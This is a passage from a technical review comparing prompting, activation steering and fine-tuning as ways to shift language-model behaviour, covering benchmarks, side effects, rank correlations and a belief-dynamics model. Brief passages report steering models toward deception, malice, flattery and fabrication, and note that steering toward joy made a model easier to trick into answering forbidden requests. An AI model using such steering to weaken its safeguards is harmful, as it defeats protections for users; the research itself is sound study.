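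Steering can work well when the right answer changes from case to case. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares techniques for making models judge arguments by their logic, whether or not the content is believable. On an accuracy scale that penalises bias, steering Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 in English and fine-tuning it scored 98.6. Steering was slightly ahead in other widely used languages (85.4 against 84.6) and behind in languages with little training text (65.3 against 70.1). The model can already assess logical validity to a large extent, which may make this rule an easier target than a set of random weights.

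### What each technique has to work with

Each benchmark uses the same models, test requests and judge for every technique, but the techniques receive different information about the target and different amounts of data and tuning.

In AxBench, the prompt's author sees the same description of the concept that the judge uses to score the answers. The trained methods get only example texts. Yang and colleagues reprint the instructions for writing those texts, under which they should avoid copying words from the description where possible. Access to the description helps prompting, because the prompt can name exactly what the judge will score.

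Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This isn't a problem when measuring how far a model can move, since a model that responds well to instructions really is easy to move. But the ranking of techniques may not hold for all models, since prompting might do much worse on a model that has only been pre-trained.

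Comparisons of steering with prompting mostly give steering more tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five requests and tested it on another five, but they tried only one prompt per concept. Choosing the best of 14 prompts would give prompting a similar advantage and would probably increase its lead over steering.

More careful tuning can also improve a method that seemed weak. Jørgensen and Hansen brought sparse autoencoder features close to the LoRA score on AxBench, though still short of prompting. They found features that matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts, then chose a strength for each feature from 20 candidates. However, they kept only the 50 best matches, after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, so the choice of targets depended partly on the method being tested. Their result shows that these features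 can steer effectively toward some concepts, but not that they can do so for a concept chosen independently.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt, on the two Gemma models. For one kind, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The other was a fixed sentence telling Gemma to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. On 50 concepts with Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 1.45 points out of 2, more than any other method, but lowered relevance by 0.51. The concept-specific prompts raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by only 0.04. On Gemma-2-2B, they beat the fixed sentence on both measures. By concept score alone, prompting would therefore rank first on Gemma-2-9B if only the fixed sentence were tested, and eighth if only the concept-specific prompts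 were.

### The same comparison with fewer examples

Yang and colleagues also trained the methods on 24 examples per concept instead of 144. The table shows how much each method raised the AxBench-style overall score in each experiment.

| Method | 2B, 144 examples | 2B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
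| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

A-PSR, a steering method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. With 144 examples, it beats the prompt on both models, and LoReFT also beats the prompt on the 2B model. With 24 examples, prompting does best on both models.

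The two experiments used different test requests and sampled answers differently, and full fine-tuning covered fewer concepts than the other methods. But the written prompt doesn't depend on the training examples, and its score changed by no more than 0.06 between the experiments, so the much larger falls for the trained methods are probably due mainly to the smaller training sets.

The ranking could change again with thousands of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a similar change as program length increased, with prompts best at short lengths and trained adapters best at long ones. Neither AxBench nor Yang and colleagues used more than 144 examples.

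Giving each technique the same data would also be a different test if nobody could state the target. Someone might have 50 of a client's past apartment choices without knowing how much weight the client gives each feature. The prompt would then have to include those choices as few-shot examples. These benchmarks don't test that case because every prompt names the target, so prompting's lead in them mainly shows that it is a good way to use a description.

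### Counting the damage

AxBench counts an answer's loss of relevance and fluency but not what the intervention does to the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues measured both. They used eleven measures of side effects, covering relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, obedience to formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, willingness to answer harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They combined these into one number:

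composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on each measure / range of that measure)

A value of 0.10 means the model got worse by an average of 10% of each measure's range. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one measure can mask a loss on another.

At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Stronger steering generally moved the model further toward the concept and did more damage. At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated results such as exam scores, but the improvement disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so the side effects depended partly on the concept.

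No steering method at any strength had both a higher concept score and a lower composite side effect than the written prompts. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one, no other method beat the prompts on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, these shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%.

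This changes the order at the top, but A-PSR still moves the models further than the written prompts, so someone who cares only about the target would choose it. Someone who also needs the model to work normally would probably choose the prompt. For a fixed purpose, an evaluator could set a limit on side effects, treat it as part of the budget like the number of examples, and report the furthest movement within it.

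The results also conflict with a common argument for steering, which is that it changes the intended behaviour with little effect on anything else. Ostermann and colleagues call this *specificity*, one of eight criteria they use to compare adaptation methods. They rate it as a demonstrated strength of steering and give prompting a mixed rating. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The direct measurements are better evidence, at least for these two models, because the ratings summarise earlier studies, many of which looked for only a few side effects.

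A user can undo the damage to a model's unrelated abilities by deleting the prompt or switching off the steering vector before giving it an unrelated task. After full fine-tuning, the developer has to restore the old parameters. Yang and colleagues kept each intervention in place while they tested unrelated abilities, which is realistic for a chatbot that does many things but too harsh for a tool that only chooses apartments.

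Some harmful side effects come from the target itself, whichever technique is used. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that moving Llama-3.1-8B toward joy, with either prompting or steering, made it easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. Moving it toward anger made its language more toxic but made it better at protecting private information.

Techniques also differ in how well their effects carry over to new conditions. When Yang and colleagues gave the requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the written prompts kept all of the gain they had produced in English on the smaller model and 95% of it on the larger one. A-PSR and LoRA kept 92% to 96%, and LoReFT kept about 80%. For most methods, the concept still appeared about as often as in English, but the answers became less relevant.

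### Larger models and a common test bench

Nearly all of these results come from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model used in the emotion study. In AxBench, prompting improved more than the other techniques on the larger model, and current frontier models follow instructions far better than any of the models tested here. Prompting's lead may therefore be larger on frontier models, although following instructions better doesn't necessarily make a model harder to steer or fine-tune. Outside researchers can't check this on closed models, because steering requires access to the activations.

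*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source IBM toolkit for running such comparisons, with a common interface for many methods. It groups the methods by whether they act on the input, the model's parameters or structure, its activations and attention, or the way it picks output tokens. The first three groups correspond to prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. The user supplies test cases and a way to score the answers, and the toolkit runs each method on the same cases. It can also combine methods and try a range of settings for each.

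The main demonstration uses only one method, which increases Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to the instructions in its prompt, at strengths from 5 to 30. The model followed instructions best at strengths of about 10 to 15. Above that, it followed them less well and the quality of its answers fell.

For the apartment rules, the toolkit would use the same model, pairs and scoring for all three techniques, but the evaluator would still have to set each technique's budget and decide how much damage to accept.

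## Do the techniques agree on which targets and models are hard to move?

Suppose prompting gives two models normalised gains of 0.5 and 0.6 toward the odd apartment rule, and steering gives them 0.2 and 0.3. Prompting moves both models further than steering does, but the second model is easier to move with either technique. If every technique put the models in the same order, a single number could rank them, even though the size of the gains would differ between techniques.

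The ranking of targets matters too. If the rules that are hardest to prompt for are the easiest to steer toward, a model's average score will depend on how well the evaluator's chosen rules suit the technique. Whether one number can describe a model therefore depends on whether the techniques agree on the ranking of models and targets, not on whether their scores are at the same level.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are:

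ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### Personality traits and public figures

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering and prompting in Llama 3.1 8B on 50 behaviours from five categories. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores for four of the categories, with ranks in brackets.

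| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 (1) | 87.9 (3) |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception | 71.3 (2) | 69.4 (4) |
| Persona archetypes | A pirate | 67.1 (3) | 88.7 (2) |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 (4) | 89.1 (1) |

The rank differences are −2, −2, 1 and 3, so Σd² = 18 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The categories that were easiest to steer toward were mostly the hardest to prompt for.

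Four categories are far too few to establish the strong disagreement that this correlation suggests. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and 8 of them give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, so unrelated rankings would produce one that strong a third of the time. Three of the prompting scores are also within 1.2 points of one another. Treating those three as tied changes ρ to −0.26, and the ordinary correlation between the scores is only −0.10.

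The steering order is uncertain. In describing how scores changed with steering strength, Bas and Novak write that persona archetypes peaked higher than personality traits and misalignment behaviours. That contradicts the order in the table, and using their description instead would put ρ between −0.2 and −0.4. They give no average in the text for the fifth category, style and format, but report that its results varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

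They think this is because steering can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, since a prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use information about her from its training data. But they steered every behaviour at the same layer, and a different layer might have worked better for public figures. Steering also lowered the answers' average relevance to 44.0 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88. The steering scores therefore include a lot of text that barely answered the question.

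Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third technique in their methods, but they report no scores for it.

### Nine kinds of target

SteerEval, the benchmark with three levels of detail, offers a better test. Xu and colleagues scored two kinds of prompt and several kinds of steering vector on nine kinds of target (personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels), with eight targets of each kind. Averaging the overall scores over their three models and ranking the nine kinds gives these correlations between methods:

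| | Instruction | Prompt with three example pairs | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three example pairs | 0.92 | | |
| DiffMean | −0.32 | −0.05 | |
| RePS | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The two prompts produce nearly the same ranking of targets, and so do the two steering methods, but there is almost no agreement between prompting and steering. With nine items, a correlation must be at least about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so the agreement within each technique is probably real, while the correlations between techniques are indistinguishable from zero. Using normalised gains instead of final scores changes the correlation between the three-example prompt and RePS from 0.20 to −0.12, so differences in baseline don't explain the disagreement.

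Targets that require exact wording cause much of this pattern. Personality targets of this type ranked first of the nine kinds of target under both prompts and eighth under both steering methods. Without the exact-wording targets, the correlation between the two steering methods falls to 0.49, and correlations between techniques range from −0.66 to 0.54. The six remaining kinds of target are too few to interpret that range.

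Other experiments suggest that steering is especially poor at controlling the surface form of a text. Fan and colleagues sorted 150 concepts by how abstract they were, and steering vectors succeeded much less often with concrete ones such as emoji use and punctuation style. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that its steering method did well against prompting on AxBench, but that prompting remained stronger on IFEval, where the instructions are more complex.

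There is much less evidence about fine-tuning. AxBench tested prompting, LoRA and steering on the same concepts, but its average scores don't show whether concepts that were hard for one technique were also hard for the others.

### Steering ranks targets similarly in different models

Targets that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in another. In 2024, Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about personas, and calculated the steering slope for each. The rank correlation of these slopes between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B was 0.77. It fell to 0.59 when they added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They also tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the rankings were similar for every pair of models.

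They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The evidence supports this for the *order* of the targets, but it doesn't show that models are equally steerable. If every slope were twice as steep in one model as in another, the rank correlation would still be 1.

A badly written dataset could also make an easy target look hard to move. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled with a particular letter, or was "yes" instead of "no", even though they had balanced the answers when building the vectors. The letter that worked better differed between datasets, so part of the shared ranking could come from such quirks.

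The choice of layer is a less likely explanation for the low scores. When all layers were searched again for the datasets with the worst results, the best layer was almost always the one already used.

### Which targets have a usable vector?

A steering vector is an average over many contrasts, so it should work best when the contrasts point in similar directions. If two differences in activations point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the average represents neither. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this with the cosine of the angle between each difference and the final vector v:

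directional agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(v, h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for the two answers in contrast i. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The tests covered 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement, and moved the answer the wrong way less often. It did so in about a third of cases overall, and in 3% to 50% of cases depending on the dataset. Steering was also more effective when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction can't represent well.

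The exact steering vector seems to matter less than one might expect. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each dataset using seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer itself. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet no format was clearly better than the others, and steering tended to work well on the same datasets with each format.

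Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work to six newer models. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖average h⁺ − average h⁻‖² / (variance of h⁺ + variance of h⁻)

The ratio is the squared distance between the two groups of activations divided by their total variance over all dimensions. Its correlation with the steering slope was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, counting every combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

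Some of that correlation may come from how the measure is calculated, because the distance in the numerator is also the length of the steering vector, which affects the slope. But this can't explain the whole result, because directional agreement doesn't depend on the vector's length and still correlated with the slope at 0.63 to 0.82.

### Why did separation predict nothing for Bas and Novak?

Bas and Novak also tested whether the distance between positive and negative examples predicted how well steering worked. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045. They concluded that such statistics are of little use for predicting success, which seems to contradict the results above.

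The main reason may be that Bas and Novak left out the spread. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested distance, the numerator of their ratio, on its own on the persona datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, distance had a correlation of −0.03 with the slope, while the full ratio reached 0.70. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, distance alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72, so Bas and Novak might not have found a null result if they had used one of those.

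This explanation is incomplete, because the *rank* correlation for distance alone in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.49, and Bas and Novak's was −0.12. The studies also measured success differently. A slope measures how a preference changes from the baseline, whereas Bas and Novak averaged the judge's scores for free text, which partly depend on how often the model already showed the behaviour. Bas and Novak are also unclear about what they mean by separation. They describe it once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the examples, and the second wouldn't be a property of the vector.

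### Reading the answer before the last layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different kind of predictor. A language model normally turns activations into words only after its last layer. The *logit lens* applies this final step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. Billa's predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next word first.

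He tested it on 24 sets of prompts. Each set used a single sentence pattern and had two possible answers, with about 22 prompts per answer. He built vectors that pushed the model toward one fixed answer and recorded how much they raised that answer's probability. The rank correlation between the logit-lens score at its best layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Scores from Gemma-2-2B also predicted the steering effects in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88), in line with Tan and colleagues' finding that targets that are easier to steer in one model tend to be easier in others.

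The overall correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, since many sets had a score near zero and almost no steering effect. Among sets with scores above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though at least 0.84 in three others. One clear exception was grammatical gender, where the score was 0.50 but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the baseline probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement, but this is unconvincing because the probability could have risen by about 0.6.

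The more important limitation for arbitrary targets is that the prediction worked only for tasks of the same form. When Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was 0.18. Each of his vectors also pushes every prompt toward a single word. One made Gemma-2-2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". So a good score on this test wouldn't show that a vector could teach a model an apartment rule.

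Separability and the logit lens can give different results. Billa trained a classifier that told the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. He argues that the direction also has to line up with the model's output, which happened only in later layers for his factual prompts. Persona vectors, by contrast, often work in middle layers, so no fixed layer suits every target.

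Braun and colleagues, Bhattarai and Alhanai, and Billa all tested their predictors only on steering. If directional agreement also predicted which rules were hard to fine-tune or prompt for, that would be good evidence that difficulty depends on the target and the model rather than the technique. If it predicted only which rules were hard to steer toward, it would probably be measuring how well a target suits steering with a single vector.

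### Three models and four methods

The ranking of models is harder to study because most papers use only a few. SteerEval again provides a small comparison. These are the overall scores out of 4, averaged over the nine kinds of target.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
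| DiffMean | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| RePS | 2.56 | 2.18 | 2.22 |

Gemma ranks last with the three-example prompt but first with both RePS and the plain instruction, so the rankings don't simply split between prompting and steering. Adding examples helped Llama a lot and Gemma hardly at all. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the ranking of models as much as switching from a prompt to a steering vector does, although the two prompts ranked the targets very similarly.

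Among the three models that one judge scored in the emotion experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, steering worked best on Llama-3.1-70B, then Gemma3-4B, then Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning gave the reverse order. The two small models were within four points of each other under both techniques, so the only reliable finding is that the large model was the easiest to steer and the hardest to fine-tune.

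*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, LoRA and steering vectors on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but the models didn't all have the same targets. The 2B and 9B models each had their own sets of 500 concepts, and the two larger models had 100 concepts taken from one of the 9B sets. A fair ranking of the models by how hard they are to move would have to use only those 100 concepts and leave out the 2B model.

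### Six models and one decision rule

The experiment on judging arguments by their logic in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing a decision rule. It covers six models and all three techniques. Under this rule, "dolphins live in the desert" is a valid conclusion from "all things that have fins live in the desert" and "dolphins have fins".

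The score is accuracy × (1 − gap), where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose validity matches their plausibility and those where the two conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 percentage points scores 72.

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The steering adapted to each argument, unlike a fixed vector. A small trained network predicted the activations the model would have if letters replaced the argument's nouns, as in "all A are B", and steering moved the model's activations toward that prediction. The table gives the English scores.

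| Model | Baseline | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 | 97.6 | 96.3 |

Final scores under prompting mostly follow the baseline, so normalised gains are a fairer basis for ranking the models. The rank correlations of these gains are 0.14 between steering and fine-tuning, −0.37 between steering and prompting, and 0.49 between fine-tuning and prompting. With six models, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would be significant. The steering scores are also within 2.6 points of one another, so small errors could easily change the models' order.

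Mistral-7B is the only exception that noise can't explain. Prompting moved it 6% of the way to a perfect score and steering moved it 94%, though a different prompt might have worked much better.

The techniques agree more in other languages, where scores are further from the ceiling. The paper gives results for all techniques on three models in six widely used languages and in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. With both steering and fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B ranks first, Qwen-2.5-7B second and Mistral-7B third in both groups of languages, by either final score or normalised gain. Two random orders of three models would match one time in six, so this match is weak evidence. The shared order may also reflect how well each model knows the languages more than how readily it adopts a rule.

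### Splitting the variation

A study that covers every combination of model, target and technique can measure agreement directly. The gain for model m, target t and technique k can be written as a sum:

gain = overall average + M(m) + T(t) + K(k) + MT(m,t) + MK(m,k) + TK(t,k) + remainder

M is how easy the model is to move in general, T is how easy the target is to reach, and K is how well the technique works. MK is the extra movement when a technique suits a particular model, and the other pairs work the same way. One number per model is useful if M varies a lot between models and MK varies little.

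SteerEval is large enough for a rough version. Splitting the variation in its overall scores for three models, nine kinds of target and two methods (the three-example prompt and RePS) gives these shares:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Technique | 37.0% |
| Target | 28.8% |
| Target and technique together | 25.2% |
| Model and target together | 3.4% |
| Model and technique together | 2.8% |
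| Model | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 2.3% |

How well a technique suits a model accounts for more than five times as much variation as how easily the model moves overall. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), but there is no clear sign that any of the three models is easier to move overall (p ≈ 0.34). How well a technique suits a target accounts for far more variation than either.

These shares come from three instruction-tuned models of similar size. A sample ranging from weak to frontier models would probably show larger differences between models. The existing data also don't cover fine-tuning or decision rules.

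### The missing experiment

No published study seems to rank many models under all three techniques on a broad set of decision rules. Such a study could test ten open models on 50 sets of random attribute weights, with 25 of the sets the exact opposites of the other 25. The opposites matter because Miehling and colleagues found that prompts often move a model further in one direction than in the other. Every technique would get the same description of each rule, the same examples, and the same limits on computation and side effects.

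Each technique should also have at least two methods, such as a written rule and few-shot examples for prompting. Otherwise an apparent difference between techniques could come from the particular prompt used, and in SteerEval a difference between two prompts was enough to reorder the models. Running everything twice would take 10 × 50 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 6,000 interventions, including 2,000 training runs. With 100 test pairs each, the models would make 600,000 choices. This is a lot of work but feasible with small adapters.

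Repeated runs are needed to measure noise, which makes the techniques' rankings look less similar than they are. If two runs of each technique correlate at 0.6, and the two techniques correlate with each other at 0.5, their correlation without noise would be about 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Correcting for noise matters most for fine-tuning on a handful of examples, where results vary greatly between runs.

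The variances of the terms then show how far a model's average score would carry over to other techniques and targets:

reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MK)/k + V(MT)/t + V(remainder)/(kt)]

V is the variance of each term, and k and t are now the numbers of techniques and targets averaged over. Suppose the variances are 4 for M, 6 for MK, 10 for MT and 20 for the remainder. With one technique and 50 targets, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.38. Increasing the number of targets to 1,000 raises it only to 0.40, because adding targets doesn't shrink the model-by-technique term, MK. Using three techniques with 50 targets raises it to 0.63.

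## Do the techniques work through a common mechanism?

If a prompt and a steering vector change the same quantity inside a model, an evaluator could calculate the effect of one from the measured effect of the other. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering vectors and examples in the prompt both change the model's *belief* in a concept, meaning the probability it assigns to one way of answering, such as the way a narcissist would.

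### Examples add evidence and steering shifts the prior

Let c be the target way of answering and c′ every other way. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt x with N examples,

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right, which we call b, is the model's log odds before it reads any examples (the *prior* log odds). The second term is the evidence from the examples.

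In these experiments every example shows the target answer, so each one is evidence for c over c′. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each example, but language models gain less from later ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example adds A/n^α to the evidence, with α between 0 and 1. Summing over N examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). With α at 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice the evidence.

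The steering term relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model's activations are roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept. If the log odds of a concept depend linearly on the activation's position along its direction, then adding m times that direction raises the log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Because the shift doesn't depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. The full model is

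log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the logistic function turns this into the chance of the target answer. (Here m is the steering strength, and α is only an exponent.)

### How many shots is one unit of steering worth?

The target answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

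With the invented values a = 2, b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, this reduces to N\* = (4 − m)².

| Steering strength m | Shots needed to reach 50% | Chance of target answer, no shots | Chance of target answer, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 0.005% | 12% |
| 0 | 16 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.25% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 99.8% |

Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log odds, but the number of shots needed to match it depends on how many the prompt already has. The first unit replaces 7 shots, the second 5 and the third 3. With 100 shots in the prompt, matching one unit of steering would take another 21.

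This exchange rate is based on what the interventions do, unlike a count of bits. Without shots, one unit of the vector raises the chance of the target answer by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 38 points with 16 shots. An evaluator who tested the vector only without shots would probably call it useless.

### Testing the formula

The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. The model read statements and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would say each one. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, which balances out any general tendency to answer "yes".

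Bigelow and colleagues tested prompts with up to 128 examples at 33 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. For each persona, they fitted the formula's four parameters to part of the data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, and the formula still predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

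Another test comes closer to an arbitrary decision rule. The model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples it was given switched the labels' meanings. It needed many more examples to learn this than to learn a persona, and the correlation was 0.96. The right label changes from sentence to sentence, so here a fixed vector helped a model follow a different mapping from cases to answers.

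These correlations are high partly because the test was easy. Between −1 and 1, the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so most of the held-out strengths were close to ones used in the fit, and almost any smooth curve would have predicted them well. The formula also can't make predictions for a new persona until its parameters are fitted to that persona. A harder test would estimate a from runs without shots and γ and α from runs without steering, then predict the results of combining shots and steering.

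The S-shaped curves are weak evidence of a common mechanism on their own, because any intervention that moves the logits steadily in one direction will produce them. The effects of few-shot examples and steering also add on the log-odds scale, which is more informative.

### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only for a limited range of steering strengths, roughly −3 to 3 for some of Llama's personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Beyond that range, the chance that the model gives the persona's answer drifts back to 50%, even with a long list of examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. In the others, it usually worked at only one or a few layers.

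The formula also allows only two ways of answering, the target's and everything else, but apartment rules form a continuum. If the ordinary rule and the odd rule agree on a pair of apartments, that example is no evidence for one over the other. N would have to count only the informative examples, and the evidence from each would depend on which rules were still plausible.

The formula has no term for written instructions or fine-tuning. Someone could treat an instruction as a fixed amount of evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this. Leaving out instructions is a serious gap, because they did best in most of the direct comparisons between techniques.

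### Prompts act on some tokens and barely touch others

A steering vector usually adds the same numbers to the activations of every token. *Steer Like the LLM* tests whether a prompt does the same. It takes an answer that a model wrote under an instruction, runs the model over the same answer without the instruction, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The difference at each token is what the instruction contributed there. For an instruction to flatter the user, the difference in Llama-3.2-3B's activations was large for some tokens and close to zero for others.

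A-PSR, which scored well against written prompts on AxBench, comes from this analysis. It replaces the fixed steering strength with one that depends on the current activation:

h ← h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + c)

Training sets the vector v and the numbers w and c so that the steered activations match those the prompt would have produced. A-PSR steers at every layer, while a simpler version, S-PSR, steers at only one.

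The table shows how strongly three models expressed a target trait (malice, flattery or making things up), scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over the three traits. For a fair comparison, the researchers estimated each steering method's score at the same level of coherence as the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
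| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token helps a lot when steering acts on one layer. When vectors are added at every layer, constant strength works about as well, apparently because the model's later layers move the effect to the tokens where it is needed. An ordinary steering vector may therefore end up having a similar effect to a prompt, even though it starts out quite different.

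Imitation works less well for formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when they were in the prompt and 72% with the best imitation. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to those the prompt produces, which suggests that these instructions don't act along a single direction. Some of them also contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and one vector per kind of instruction can't represent different numbers. Likewise, one vector per kind of decision rule can't represent different attribute weights.

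These results don't contradict the belief model. Bigelow and colleagues measured a single yes-or-no token, averaged over many prompts, while *Steer Like the LLM* examined activations across long answers. Two interventions can shift a one-word choice by the same amount while changing different activations. An apartment choice is one letter, so the belief model's additive formula may fit it better than it would fit a written recommendation.

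### Can steering stand in for a missing prompt?

Zhu and Zhu (2026) look for a connection between prompting and steering in attention (*One Token Can Be Enough*). Each earlier token has a *value*, which is the information it contributes, and a weight that depends on how relevant it is to the current token. Attention outputs the weighted average of the values. A prompt adds tokens to this average, while steering changes the weight and value of an existing token.

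Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and a prompt would add a token with weight 3 and value 6. Their total weight would be 4, and their weighted average value would be (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5. If steering gives the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, the output is the same as with the prompt. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists under certain conditions, mainly that the token's weight can be changed without changing its value.

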